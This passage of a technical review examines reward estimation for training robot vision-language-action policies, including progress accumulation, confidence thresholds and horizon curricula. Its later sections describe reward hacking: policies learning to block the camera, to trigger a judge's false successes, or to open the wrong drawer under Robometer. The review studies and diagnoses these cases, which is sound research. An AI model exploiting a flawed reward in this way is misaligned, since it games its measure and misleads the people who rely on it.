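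But the rule damps real setbacks in the same way. Suppose a robot makes progress that the critic scores as +40, then undoes all of it, which the critic scores as −40. The gap becomes 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 of its original size, so the total is 16% even though the scene is back where it started. After four such cycles, which take 512 steps with a milestone every 64 steps, the total reaches 50%. With scores of +80 and −80, it reaches 87% after two cycles.

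Whether a robot could collect this credit depends on how VLAC scores a loss of progress. Under the labelling rule of Zhai and colleagues, going from 0% to 40% is labelled +40, and going back is labelled −66.7. Each label is a percentage of the progress still remaining, so the second subtracts 66.7% of 60 points, or 40 points, and returns the total to zero. A critic that reproduced its labels perfectly would therefore give the robot no net credit, as long as the labels stayed within range.

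If a robot that is 90% done loses all its progress, the label is −900%, because the 90-point loss is nine times the 10-point gap that remained. That is far outside the limits that Bai and colleagues give for the critic. At the lower limit of −100%, the gap doubles to 20 points and the estimate falls only to 80%. Since a single comparison can at most double the gap, the rule can register a total loss in one step only from 50% or below.

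In the soup example, if the can fell when the estimate was 90% and rolled back to its starting place, the estimate would drop 10 points to 80%. If the can then lay there for the rest of the rollout, later comparisons with the new milestone would show no change, and the estimate would stay at 80%. If the robot picked the can up and carried it back to the point it fell from, a correct value of +90 would raise the estimate to 98%, which might end the rollout with the can still in the gripper.

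A value of −20 at the first milestone gives a total of −20%, even though Bai and colleagues describe the total as lying between 0 and 100. Their printed algorithm doesn't clip it. Clipping at zero would keep the total in range, but it would remove only the negative random errors when a robot is idle, leaving the positive ones.

The public code does not show how the implementation handles these cases. In February 2026, the repository of Bai and colleagues still listed the training code as coming soon. The release page for InternRobotics' *VLAC* has a program that returns both critic values and running totals, but does not show how it computes one from the other.

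Measuring setbacks on a different scale avoids most of these problems. Tan and colleagues measure forward movement as a share of the remaining gap, but backward movement as a share of the progress already made. Losing all progress then counts as −100% from any starting point, and they prove that total progress always stays between 0 and 100%.

| Event | EVOLVE-VLA's rule, as printed | Tan and colleagues' rule |
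|---|---|---|
| Complete undoing at 40% | Falls to 0% if the critic gives −66.7 | Falls to 0% if the critic gives −100 |
| Complete undoing at 90% | Falls to 80% at the critic's limit of −100 | Falls to 0% if the critic gives −100 |
| Critic value of −20 at the start | Falls to −20% | Stays at 0% |

Tan and colleagues also found that a running total drifts over long rollouts, so they average it with two other estimates. One compares the current images with the start of the task, and the other compares them with an image of the goal. On three physical tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the running total alone, 65.7% for comparison with the start, and 62.5% for comparison with the goal. This is better evidence for averaging than EVOLVE-VLA provides, because the three estimates measure the same quantity from different reference points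 and so make partly different errors. They still share one model and one set of cameras, and averaging doesn't remove errors common to all three.

### Results on LIBERO

Bai and colleagues tested each policy 50 times on each of the ten tasks in a suite. They started from policies trained on either 50 demonstrations per task or only one:

| LIBERO suite | 50 demonstrations | After practice | One demonstration | After practice |
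|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.3% | 95.4% | 65.1% | 73.4% |
| Object | 90.1% | 97.4% | 40.1% | 70.0% |
| Goal | 89.8% | 95.8% | 57.2% | 64.7% |
| Long | 85.8% | 94.4% | 15.1% | 37.1% |
| Average, as reported | 89.2% | 95.8% | 43.6% | 61.3% |

The reported average of 43.6% is slightly too low, since the four figures above it average 44.4%. That makes the gain from practice about 17 points instead of 17.7.

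Results with one demonstration suggest that a separate critic can help when the policy's own confidence is misleading, which the averages for strong policies do not show. On the Long suite, T²VLA's confidence-based reward made a one-demonstration policy worse, whereas EVOLVE-VLA raised a similar policy from 15.1% to 37.1%. EVOLVE-VLA's critic, VLAC, did not depend on how familiar each stage was to the policy, so it could give more reward to attempts that got further. EVOLVE-VLA also gained more than T²VLA on the Object suite, but it gained less on Spatial and Goal.

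In the third experiment, a policy trained only on the Long suite practised the tasks of the Object suite. Its success rate rose from 0% to 20.8% with practice. Graded scores mattered here because VLAC could rank failed attempts by how far they got, which was enough to produce the first successes.

The tasks were new to the policy but related to its training, which limits this result. The Object suite consists of putting groceries in a basket, and one of the Long tasks is to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Bai and colleagues also write that the reward model still benefits from task-specific context, and they hope to do without in-context examples in future. A policy that needs no demonstration of a new task may therefore still depend on a critic that is given an example of it. One demonstration per task also gave a better result than all this practice, 40.1% on the same suite.

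The recorded rollouts include behaviour that no demonstration contained. After practice, the policy tried again when it missed a grasp, adjusted when it accidentally knocked an object into a new position, and picked up a pot by its body instead of its handle. These are selected examples, and the paper gives no count of such recoveries.

### How a weak success detector can still help

To measure how much accumulation contributed, Bai and colleagues trained policies on the Long suite using different methods of computing the reward. They also tested each method on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts and calculated its *F-score*. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attempts marked as successes that really succeeded with the share of real successes that the estimator marked.

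| Reward | Critic calls | F-score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | – | – | 85.8% |
| First and last images only | 32 | 0.04 | 88.3% |
| Accumulated over 4 evenly spaced images | 96 | 0.09 | 90.1% |
| Accumulated over 8 evenly spaced images | 224 | 0.17 | 89.3% |
| Accumulated over milestone frames | 32 | 0.20 | 91.3% |

Milestones save computation because the system can reuse old critic values. Four evenly spaced images form three neighbouring pairs and required 96 calls (3 × 32), while eight images form seven pairs and required 224 (7 × 32). This suggests that the system had to compare every pair again at each check, whereas with milestones each check needs only one new comparison.

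EVOLVE-VLA reached 91.3% without its other main technique, a schedule of gradually longer attempts, which raised the success rate to 94.4%. Another table in the paper labels the 91.3% result "Vanilla Critic", which would mean it used no accumulation, but the paper's text and the comparison above both attribute the result to accumulation.

An F-score of 0.20 is very low, since marking all 200 attempts as successes would give 0.67. If the score treats success as the positive class, 0.20 means that the estimator recognised between 11 and 22 of the 100 successes, depending on how many failures it wrongly marked as successes. At 0.04, it recognised between two and four.

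A critic this poor can still train a policy because its F-score depends on a success threshold, while GRPO only compares attempts with each other. Suppose two successes score 0.6 and 0.5, two failures score 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold for success is 0.9. The estimator labels none of the attempts a success, so its F-score is zero. But it scores both successes above both failures, so GRPO gives the successes a positive advantage and the failures a negative one. Estimates can be far too low without harming the reward, as long as better attempts still score higher.

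When Bai and colleagues replaced the ranking with a threshold that turned estimated progress into a yes-or-no reward, practice raised success on the Long suite only from 85.8% to 87.7%. The threshold discards differences between attempts that fall on the same side, and it makes the reward depend on the judgment the estimator is worst at.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the ablation doesn't measure ranking directly, for example as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success scores higher. Tan and colleagues tested VLAC's 2-billion-parameter version on successful LIBERO videos and found rank correlations between estimated progress and time of only 0.19 to 0.41, depending on how densely they sampled the images. Their own 8-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.92. But this test measures how well a model orders images within one video, while GRPO uses only the final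 scores of different attempts at the same task.

A low F-score does matter for stopping. If training used a similar threshold, the estimator would rarely detect success, and most successful rollouts would continue until the time limit. Stopping late is usually less harmful than stopping early, though.

Accumulation plausibly contributed to the improvement, but this is unproven and less certain than the table suggests because the paper gives no error bars. With 500 test trials per policy, the 3-point difference between 88.3% and 91.3% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points from chance alone, not counting variation between training runs, which can be larger. Chance could also easily explain why the higher F-score goes with a lower success rate when comparing four and eight images. The full method's gain from 85.8% to 94.4% is too large for test noise to explain, so practice with VLAC's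 rewards clearly helped on these tasks.

Simulation results don't show whether the same smoothing would work with real cameras. A smudge on a lens, a reflection or a badly placed arm can distort every comparison in a rollout in the same direction, and the product formula compounds such errors. Developers of a deployed robot would also have to choose the milestone interval and the stopping threshold without a simulator's success rate to show which settings worked.

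### Withholding reward when the match is uncertain

Another way to handle unreliable estimates is to ignore them. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gives a reward only when a rollout clearly matches a later part of a successful demonstration than any it has matched before.

RARM, the Reference-Anchored Reward Model, compares five-frame video clips. It learned this from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without any robot data. During training, clips from the same short stretch of a video count as similar. Clips from elsewhere in the video, from other videos, or from the same stretch played backwards count as different. For a new robot task, the model needs one recording of the task done successfully as a reference. Each reference clip gets a progress value equal to its position in the recording.

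During practice, RARM compares the robot's latest clip with every reference clip and finds the best match. It accepts the match only if the similarity score reaches a threshold, which it sets separately for each reference clip:

threshold = (highest score of this clip against clips of the reference itself) − 0.5

Separate thresholds are necessary because distinctive movements score higher than uneventful ones. If the score reaches the threshold and the matched clip is further along than any accepted before, progress moves up to that clip and the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, progress stays the same and the reward is 0.

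Under this rule, a robot gains nothing by repeatedly doing and undoing the same step. A false match earns at most one unit of reward. But if the model wrongly matches a robot that is 20% through the task with a clip at 80%, the robot earns nothing for the real progress in between.

In simulation, RARM gave the best overall results on nine tasks with policies trained from scratch, ahead of GVL, Robometer and Tan and colleagues' reward model. On a physical two-armed robot, Yang and colleagues used it with DSRL to improve a pretrained policy, π₀. The table gives successes in 30 test attempts after 90 practice rollouts:

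| Task | Before practice | Success-or-failure reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The strongest evidence for withholding doubtful rewards comes from the hand-over task, where Robometer's frequent but unreliable rewards led to fewer successes than a single reward at the end of each attempt.

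The simulated runs added a reward of 5 for true task success, and on the physical robot an operator recorded success or failure after every rollout. A false progress reward is less dangerous when a true success signal accompanies it, so these results do not show that RARM can replace an oracle.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the confidence threshold with one successful and one failed attempt to fold a shirt. The failed attempt collected half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, and 1.89 times as much without it. With Robometer, it collected 0.88 times as much, but this comparison used RARM's reward rule for every model. That rule ignores falling estimates, so Robometer could not lower its score after a drop.

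A threshold that is too strict, however, rejects good matches along with bad ones and leaves the robot with almost no reward between start and finish. Yang and colleagues tested one version with a very strict threshold and another with no threshold on one LIBERO task and one task from MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. Both versions did worse than the full model.

Because its progress estimate never goes down, RARM also does not penalise a robot for dropping the can or reward it for picking the can up again. The robot earns a reward only when it gets further than before. Policies trained with RARM could still recover to some extent. When Yang and colleagues pushed the simulated arm 10 cm off course, success fell from 95.6% to 78.9% with RARM and from 48.8% to 34.7% with Robometer. With a 20 cm push, both kinds of policy lost about half their successes.

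If the threshold is based on one demonstration, a robot may also receive no reward for a good solution that looks unfamiliar, such as picking up a pot by its body when the demonstration shows it picked up by the handle. Yang and colleagues allow for differences in speed and small detours but leave distinct strategies as an open problem.

The opposite error is more serious for a robot that works without an oracle. RARM's confidence measures resemblance to the reference, and an empty gripper that follows the usual path to the basket may match it closely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in contact and grip can decide the outcome but hardly change the image. If a missed grasp matches the reference closely enough, it passes the threshold every time.

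## Training on short attempts first and lengthening them

Smoothing doesn't stop errors from building up over a long attempt, so EVOLVE-VLA also keeps attempts short early in training. Each new stage of training raises the maximum number of steps in an attempt, a method Bai and colleagues call *progressive horizon extension*. The robot always starts at the beginning of the task, so at first it practises only the opening moves.

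The paper doesn't say how many stages it uses or how long they are, so the schedule below is an invented example for one of its tasks, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. The example assumes a milestone frame every 64 steps and a full horizon of 512 steps. *dVLA-RL* (2026), another training method for VLA models, uses 512 steps as its fixed limit for LIBERO-Long.

| Stage | Maximum steps | Milestone comparisons | What a good attempt achieves by the cutoff |
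|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 2 | The burner is on |
| 2 | 320 | 5 | The burner is on and the gripper holds the pot |
| 3 | 512 | 8 | The pot stands on the burner |

In stage 1, an attempt that turned the knob might score 0.4 at the cutoff, and one that missed it 0.1. No attempt comes near 1.0, but the higher score is enough for GRPO to reinforce turning the knob. In stage 2, the robot turns the knob again and has time to reach for the pot, but only stage 3 leaves enough time to finish.

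The argument for training on short attempts first and lengthening them is that short attempts need fewer uncertain comparisons, early subtasks give a usable signal before the robot can complete the whole task, and the robot can later chain together the parts it has learned.

### Methods that change something else

Like a cutoff, discounting reduces the influence of the distant future, but it leaves attempts at full length. A cutoff ends the attempt early, so the robot never visits the situations that would have followed. Discounting would do little in EVOLVE-VLA because each rollout receives only one reward.

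A *reverse curriculum* starts the robot near the goal, for example with the pot just above the burner, and moves the starting point back as the policy improves. The robot can therefore succeed from the first day of training. But *Humanoid Horizon* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that someone has to specify those starting positions and reset the robot to them.

Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, instead starts attempts at the stage where the policy currently fails. In simulation, this raised success on a lifting task from 36.3% to 99.0%, averaged over the middle half of the training runs, and on two other tasks by 9.3 and 2.2 percentage points. Wong objects that a robot starting from ordinary positions has to repeat everything it has mastered before it reaches the part it finds difficult, which is also true of progressive horizon extension.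 A simulator can start an attempt with a pot already in the gripper, but a physical robot usually has to pick it up first.

Developers can also order practice by difficulty, choosing tasks by how often the robot has recently succeeded at them. This changes which instruction the robot receives but not how long it has to carry it out. In *PolicyTrim* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), "horizon" instead means the number of actions a VLA model executes before it processes a new camera image, and the method increases that number.

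### Fewer uncertain comparisons

Shorter attempts accumulate less error. In the earlier example of an idle robot, stopping after two milestones instead of eight cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from about 29 points to 14. A constant error of +10 per comparison then adds up to 19% instead of 57%.

Whether this helps depends on how much the attempts really differ. If half of them turn on the burner within 128 steps, the difference in their scores will usually be larger than the noise. If nearly all of them do, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and GRPO still trains on it. The final stage requires all eight comparisons again, so the schedule delays the accumulated error but doesn't remove it.

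Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a related result about planning. Their agent estimates how its environment behaves from n samples of each action in each situation, then plans with a discount factor γ that may be lower than the task's true factor, γₑ. A lower γ means a shorter planning horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

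R_max · (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √[log(2|S||A|N/δ) / 2n]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, depending on how the environment behaves. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. With γₑ = 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the first term from 90 R_max to zero but raises the factor in front of the square root from 200 R_max to 20,000 R_max. N also grows with γ, which gives the agent more ways to fit its plan to errors in the data.

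An intermediate horizon therefore gives the best bound, and that horizon gets longer as n grows. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 small random problems and in a search program that looked ahead to different depths.

Robots face the same trade-off between ignoring the future and trusting a flawed estimate, but the theory's reason for lengthening the horizon doesn't carry over. In the theory, the horizon should grow because more data makes the model more accurate. *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023) applies this to a simulated hopping robot, increasing its planning horizon from 2 to 12 steps as its learned model improved. EVOLVE-VLA's critic is frozen, so more practice doesn't make it more accurate. Its errors can also be systematic, whereas the theorem covers random errors from having too few samples.

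The critic might still become more reliable indirectly, as the policy improves. VLAC learned from recordings that its developers assumed to be successful, and a better policy produces attempts that look more like those recordings. Bai and colleagues do not report the critic's accuracy at each stage, so this remains a guess.

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead still has a policy for situations late in the task, but a robot that stops each practice attempt after 128 steps gets no practice at later stages, such as putting down the pot.

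### A signal before the first full success

Suppose a policy turns on the burner in half its attempts but completes the whole task in only 5%. In about 66% of groups of eight attempts, no attempt would complete the task, so the policy would learn nothing from those groups with a correct yes-or-no reward for the whole task. Fewer than 1% of groups would have no attempt that turned on the burner.

*h1* (2025), a study of language-model reasoning, proves in a simplified model that the number of samples needed to learn from final outcomes alone grows exponentially with the length of the task. A curriculum of increasing lengths can reduce that growth to polynomial, but the paper also shows that the curriculum is equivalent to full-length training with a reward for every step. Both results assume a verifier that makes no mistakes.

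EVOLVE-VLA's graded progress scores already distinguish early failures from near successes, so it doesn't need short attempts for that. But it combines those scores into one reward per attempt, and GRPO applies that reward equally to every action. In a 512-step attempt, the credit for lighting the burner also goes to hundreds of later actions, some of them bad. Stopping at 128 steps limits the credit to actions that could have contributed. This is probably the best argument for the schedule, and it would apply even if the critic were perfect.

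Rewarding each subtask separately is another way to assign credit. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo et al., 2026) kept attempts at full length and gave a reward whenever the simulator confirmed that a subtask was complete. On LIBERO-Long, the GR00T-N1.5 model's success rate rose from 90.6% to 96.6%, while the best method that rewarded only final success reached 92.4%. Without the simulator's confirmation, a robot would have to detect completed subtasks itself.

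Bai and colleagues justify the schedule partly by saying that success is rare early in training. That was true of their one-demonstration policy, which started with a 15.1% success rate on LIBERO-Long, but they tested the schedule on a policy that already succeeded in 85.8% of attempts.

### Chaining the parts

A robot that has learned each part of a task can still fail at the whole task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to carry large objects to their places, one after another without a reset. They compared their method, which trains one policy on all the parts at once, with a curriculum that trains the parts in sequence.

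| Training | First object placed | Both objects placed | All five placed, in a longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 88.3% | 47.2% | 3.2% |
| All parts at once | 96.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| All parts at once, with idealised starting positions | 92.7% | 67.7% | 49.8% |
| All parts at once, without protection of placed objects | 83.9% | 69.6% | 38.9% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the curriculum's weakness to too much training on the early parts. The lower rows show two further problems. A humanoid finishes one delivery in many different postures, and a policy that has practised the next delivery only from an idealised posture performs poorly from the others. The robot may also knock over an object it has just placed. The full method therefore starts each part where an earlier attempt ended, and gives no reward for the rest of an attempt once the robot has displaced the previous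 object.

Progressive horizon extension avoids idealised starting positions because the robot reaches for the pot from wherever turning the knob left its arm. The robot also keeps practising the knob, which should limit forgetting. But later steps still get less practice. If all three stages in the stove example had the same number of attempts, the robot would practise turning the knob in every attempt but placing the pot in only a third of them.

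### Tasks that an early cutoff distorts

Suppose the moka pot blocks the stove's knob. The robot has to push the pot away from the burner before it can turn the knob, but the critic scores that push as −20. By step 128, one attempt in a group of four has moved the pot, while the other three have pushed against it without moving it and score zero. GRPO gives the attempt that moved the pot an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. The short stage therefore makes moving the pot less likely, even though that attempt could have completed the task with more time.

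Clipping negative totals to zero would only produce a tie, from which the policy learns nothing. Jiang and colleagues' theorem includes an extreme case of the same problem. When γ is zero and no actions tie, the policy that always takes the action with the largest immediate reward is the only optimal one, however the environment behaves.

A short cutoff can discourage retries in a similar way. A robot that misses the knob and tries again may run out of time before it succeeds, and it then scores no better than a robot that gave up.

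Training on short attempts first can also teach a shortcut that blocks the rest of the task. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl in an open drawer and close it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboLongR* that closing an empty drawer produces an image that resembles the finished task. If the attempts are too short to do both steps, closing the drawer immediately may earn the highest score available. When the attempts get longer, the robot will be in the habit of closing the drawer and must learn to reopen it or leave it open. It can learn this only if it still puts the bowl inside on some attempts.

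In tests on a physical arm, Chen and colleagues found that the reward model ReWiND gave substantial rewards to failed attempts that had skipped a necessary step. They trained their own model on demonstrations with segments in the wrong order and gave it a memory of earlier images. It scored the correct order higher in 90% of test pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. StructRL prevents this shortcut with a rule that rewards closing a box only after the required objects are inside, but it relies on the simulator to check that they are.

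### The test on LIBERO-Long

Bai and colleagues tested the schedule by adding it to graded progress rewards, which raised success from 91.3% to 94.4%. The policy had started at 85.8%, and yes-or-no rewards had raised it only to 87.7%. The schedule accounts for the whole 3.1-point gain if the 91.3% version already used accumulated estimates, as the paper's text states. However, the paper's table labels that version "Vanilla Critic", which implies that it did not use them, and in that case accumulation may account for part of the gain.

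A difference of 3.1 points has a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points with 500 test trials per policy, before counting variation between training runs. The schedule may well have helped, but this test alone isn't enough to show that it did.

The test also does not show why the schedule helped, because Bai and colleagues did not try it with an oracle reward. If the schedule helped as much with an oracle reward as with estimated rewards, that would point to better credit assignment; if it helped more with estimated rewards, that would suggest that short attempts protect the policy from the critic's errors. A fair test would also have to match the total number of robot steps with and without the schedule, since shorter attempts use fewer steps.

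Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of schedule in simulation. Their robot always attempted the full task, but the schedule changed an extra policy input, the number of a task stage, during training. Success averaged 31.8% with this schedule and 29.8% with a constant input. This comparison doesn't isolate the schedule's effect either, because the two policies also began practice with different inputs.

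### Schedules under correct rewards

The closest controlled comparison comes from language-model agents that operate software. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, trained models of two sizes with GRPO and a correct success-or-failure reward. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The table gives average success rates:

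| Maximum turns during training | AppWorld, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 7B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Rising in jumps from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Adjusted to successful attempts | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

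The steady increase did better than both fixed limits in all four columns. The schedule with jumps, which is closer to training in stages, beat both in only two. A schedule can therefore help even when the reward contains no errors, but the benefit depends on how the limit increases. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, also begins with fewer turns because a weak policy mostly uses extra turns to prolong failed attempts.

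The most successful method in the table raises or lowers the limit as training proceeds. It takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful attempts, adds ten turns, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards that total.

A robot without an oracle would have to apply this rule to attempts that its own detector marked as successful. Suppose the detector often stops attempts at step 200 with the pot still in the gripper, and 90% of the marked attempts last 200 steps or fewer. With a margin of ten steps, the limit would drift towards 210. Attempts that needed 400 steps to put the pot on the burner would then run out of time, so their lengths could no longer raise the limit.

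## How a policy learns to exploit its estimated reward

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method in which people compare pairs of short video clips and choose the better one, a model learns a reward from their choices, and a policy trains on that reward. In an early experiment with this method, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked much like grasping on a flat image. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

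A robot that scores its own camera images has the same weakness, and nobody is watching who might notice and add the lines.

### Hacking, noise and wrong success criteria

What separates reward hacking from ordinary estimation errors is how the average error changes during training. For any policy,

average estimated reward = average true reward + average error

In reward hacking, the average error in the estimated reward grows during training, because training moves the policy towards behaviour that the estimator overrates. For example, a robot might collect credit by doing and undoing the same step. Random noise and a constant bias add about the same average error before and after training. Either could cause the estimator to overrate a single rollout, so one overrated rollout is weak evidence of reward hacking. Showing that a policy exploits its reward requires comparing estimates with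 true outcomes, both before and after training.

The outcomes treated as true in that comparison are sometimes wrong. Bai and colleagues found disagreements in both directions between their progress estimates and LIBERO's success check. In one rollout, where the robot had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the estimate reached 97% but the simulator recorded a failure. They call this a form of reward hacking. They also describe a task in which the simulator accepted a book because its coordinates met the rule, although the book was not properly inside the shelf. They illustrate this problem with the stove and moka pot task, where the simulator recorded a success and the estimate was 88%.

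The soup rollout may not be hacking in the strict sense. Bai and colleagues say that such scenes come very close to the goal, so the policy could have received the same overestimate before practice. They do not count how often failures received high estimates before and after training. The true success rate rose, so the policy did improve, but the share of overrated failures could still have grown. In the book example, the error is in the simulator's rule. A policy trained with that rule as an oracle reward could learn to leave books half outside the shelf, and its measured success rate would be perfect.

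### A judge that accepts unfinished work

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports a much clearer case. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B received images of the attempt so far and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy trained only on those outputs. Across five training runs, its reward kept rising, but it never completed the task.

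The judge's errors on three successful demonstrations show why. Gumbsch and colleagues cut each demonstration into clips that started at the beginning and ended at different moments. The judge accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg and 0.6% of those that ended afterwards, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one. A policy could easily find and repeat these errors, because the judge tended to report success as soon as the gripper picked up the nut. The 5.3% false-positive rate on demonstrations is a poor guide to the rate during training, when a policy can return to the rewarded situation and stay there.

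Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's parameters alone and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts to practise. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration with correct labels, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It then proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it raises

score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips accepted)

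With this weighting, cutting false positives by one percentage point raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely moves on from such an instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run ten separate searches of 100 steps each and keep the best result.

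| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Can into its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Square nut onto a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

For the first task, the original instruction was only to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The new one describes both objects by colour and shape and requires the nut to rest on the peg with no visible gap. The zeros in the table somewhat overstate how well the instructions work, because the search chose each instruction for its results on these same clips.

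Policies trained with the new instructions did better across the simulated tasks, by up to 40%. The judge scored only the end of each attempt in these tests, so the tests do not repeat the experiment in which the policy never succeeded. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy's success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a reward computed from the gripper's measured position.

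Every demonstration ends in success, though, with no dropped nuts or wrong objects, so the search only corrects the judge's errors on the early parts of good attempts. Some of the instructions it found are also strange. One instruction for closing a box doesn't mention the lid and accepts any final image in which the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. Policies trained with the alternative instructions still reached similar success rates, but a policy that happened to lift an open box might have found an easier way to earn the reward than closing it.

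A simpler remedy is to require the judge to be more confident before an attempt counts as a success. *VLAW* (2026) also found a vision-language judge too optimistic when it answered yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 human-labelled rollouts. A stricter threshold helps as long as the judge gives "yes" a lower probability for false successes than for real ones.

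### Opening the wrong drawer

In a *wrong-object failure*, the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. Liang and colleagues traced much of RoboReward's poor performance on their physical arm to such attempts. While the arm practised putting a bowl on the table, RoboReward reported success 51 times, 45 of them wrongly, whereas all 18 of Robometer's reports of success were correct. In the two-stage task, the untrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score. After training on RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack. The success rate had not improved, so anyone measuring it would have noticed the problem.

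*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this exploitation in Robometer that is harder to notice. A simulated robot was told to "open the middle drawer" when an upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

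The policy had learned by imitation and was a diffusion policy, which generates each movement by refining random noise. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its limit on updates. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the rollout. Control runs differed only in using the true opening of the middle drawer, supplied by the simulator, as the reward. The simulator also classified every outcome, and Robometer had no access to that information.

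| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both increased in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures were 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with the control, with a 95% margin of 3.8 points. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern. The policy, the drawers and the algorithm were identical, so the reward must be the cause.

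The published recipe subtracts a penalty for each step, adds Robometer's progress estimate and treats the task as done once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, that probability crossed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. Changing the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 didn't change whether the failures or the successes earned more reward, so the remedy in *VLAW* would not have worked here.

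Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one further out. With the true reward, success rose by 14.5 points, of which 10.8 came from attempts that left the upper drawer roughly in place.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a true reward raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. This test is less clean than the first because the starting policy had already trained on both RoboReward and Robometer.

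They then ran policies from the first experiment on a physical arm, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one, without any further training. Each row in the table covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 25.0 points. Success rose by 6.7 points under Robometer, but the margin of error is 9.2 points, so that rise could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a habit learned in simulation carries over to a real cabinet, but it does not test a policy that practises on the physical robot.

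### Why accuracy and rising success hid the fault

Before training, a developer would probably have trusted Robometer on this task. On the initial policy's rollouts, it ranked successes above failures 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.850). But most of those failures were easy to recognise. Of 424 failed attempts, 352 had opened neither drawer far enough to count, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

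0.850 = (72/424) · 0.539 + (352/424) · 0.914

Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures very well (AUROC 0.914), but it separated successes from wrong-object failures barely better than chance (0.539). The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. With the second starting policy, it did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes. Across about 21,000 rollouts from that experiment, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts had opened the wrong drawer.

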